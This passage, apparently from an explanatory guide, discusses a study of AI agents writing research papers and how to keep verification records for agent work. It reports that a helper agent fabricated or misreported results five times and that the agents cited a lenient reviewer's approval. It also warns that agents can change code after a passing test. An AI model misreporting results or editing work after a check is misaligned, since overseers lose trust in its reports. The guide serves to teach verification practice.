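A check for dishonesty would not have found the problem either. Kirgis and colleagues saw no evidence in the logs that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to improve the story. The agents dropped attractive claims that the results contradicted. Five times, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, but the coordinating agent caught it before the final draft.

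The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it mostly gave a "Weak Reject", which was milder than the experts' scores. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good paper or would have rejected anything.

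The human verdicts also call for caution, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer. But the flaws are specific enough for other experts to judge. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, they again found underpowered experiments and no new contribution. Two papers can't establish how often agents fail at research, and newer models may do better, but these two show that a complete, honest and reproducible paper can still be poor research.

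Acceptance by a conference would not establish that an AI-written paper is sound. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted. A detailed assessment by someone who has worked on the exact question is therefore stronger evidence than acceptance. Simple checks are still useful, since both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which a script could have detected in a second.

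### What to write down

A passed check is hard to interpret a month later if nobody remembers what it covered. A useful verification record has five entries. For the shop's invoice button, one might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Customers can't open each other's invoices |
| Exact version | Saved version 4f2a9c1 of the code, with the database rules of 3 October, on the shop's test server |
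| Check and result | Two-account test with 12 forbidden requests in each direction. The server refused all 24, and both customers could open their own invoices |
| Who designed it | A developer who didn't work on the button. The agent couldn't see or edit the test |
| Not checked | Staff accounts, invoices sent by email, backups |

The claim should be narrow enough for the check to support it. "The invoice button works" would be too broad, because this test covers only part of the button's security.

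The exact version matters because an agent can change the code after the test, leaving a passing result attached to code that was never tested. Jarmak ties each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the verifier and the environment in which it ran. If the agent then edits even one line, the new version has no verdict yet, however harmless the edit looks.

The result should include failures and the number of attempts, and it should allow verdicts between acceptance and rejection. Sammarco and Fries let an assessor accept a system, reject it or give a qualified acceptance. They also ask for the version of every document examined, any safety claims that lack enough support, and the assessor's name and affiliation.

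A record that the agent fills in is only asserted evidence. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent's report is enough to mark its attempt as ready for verification, but marking the work as complete requires independently observed evidence. The build system can enter the version and the test result automatically, which also saves time. A person should write the claim and list what nobody checked.

That list is the easiest entry to leave out, because admitting gaps makes the work look less finished, but it is how the shop learns what risk it is accepting. If the shop later gives its staff access to the invoice page, it can see from the record that nobody has tested staff accounts. For the manager's throwaway mock-up, the whole record can be one line: "Looked at today's version on a laptop, with invented data; checked nothing else."
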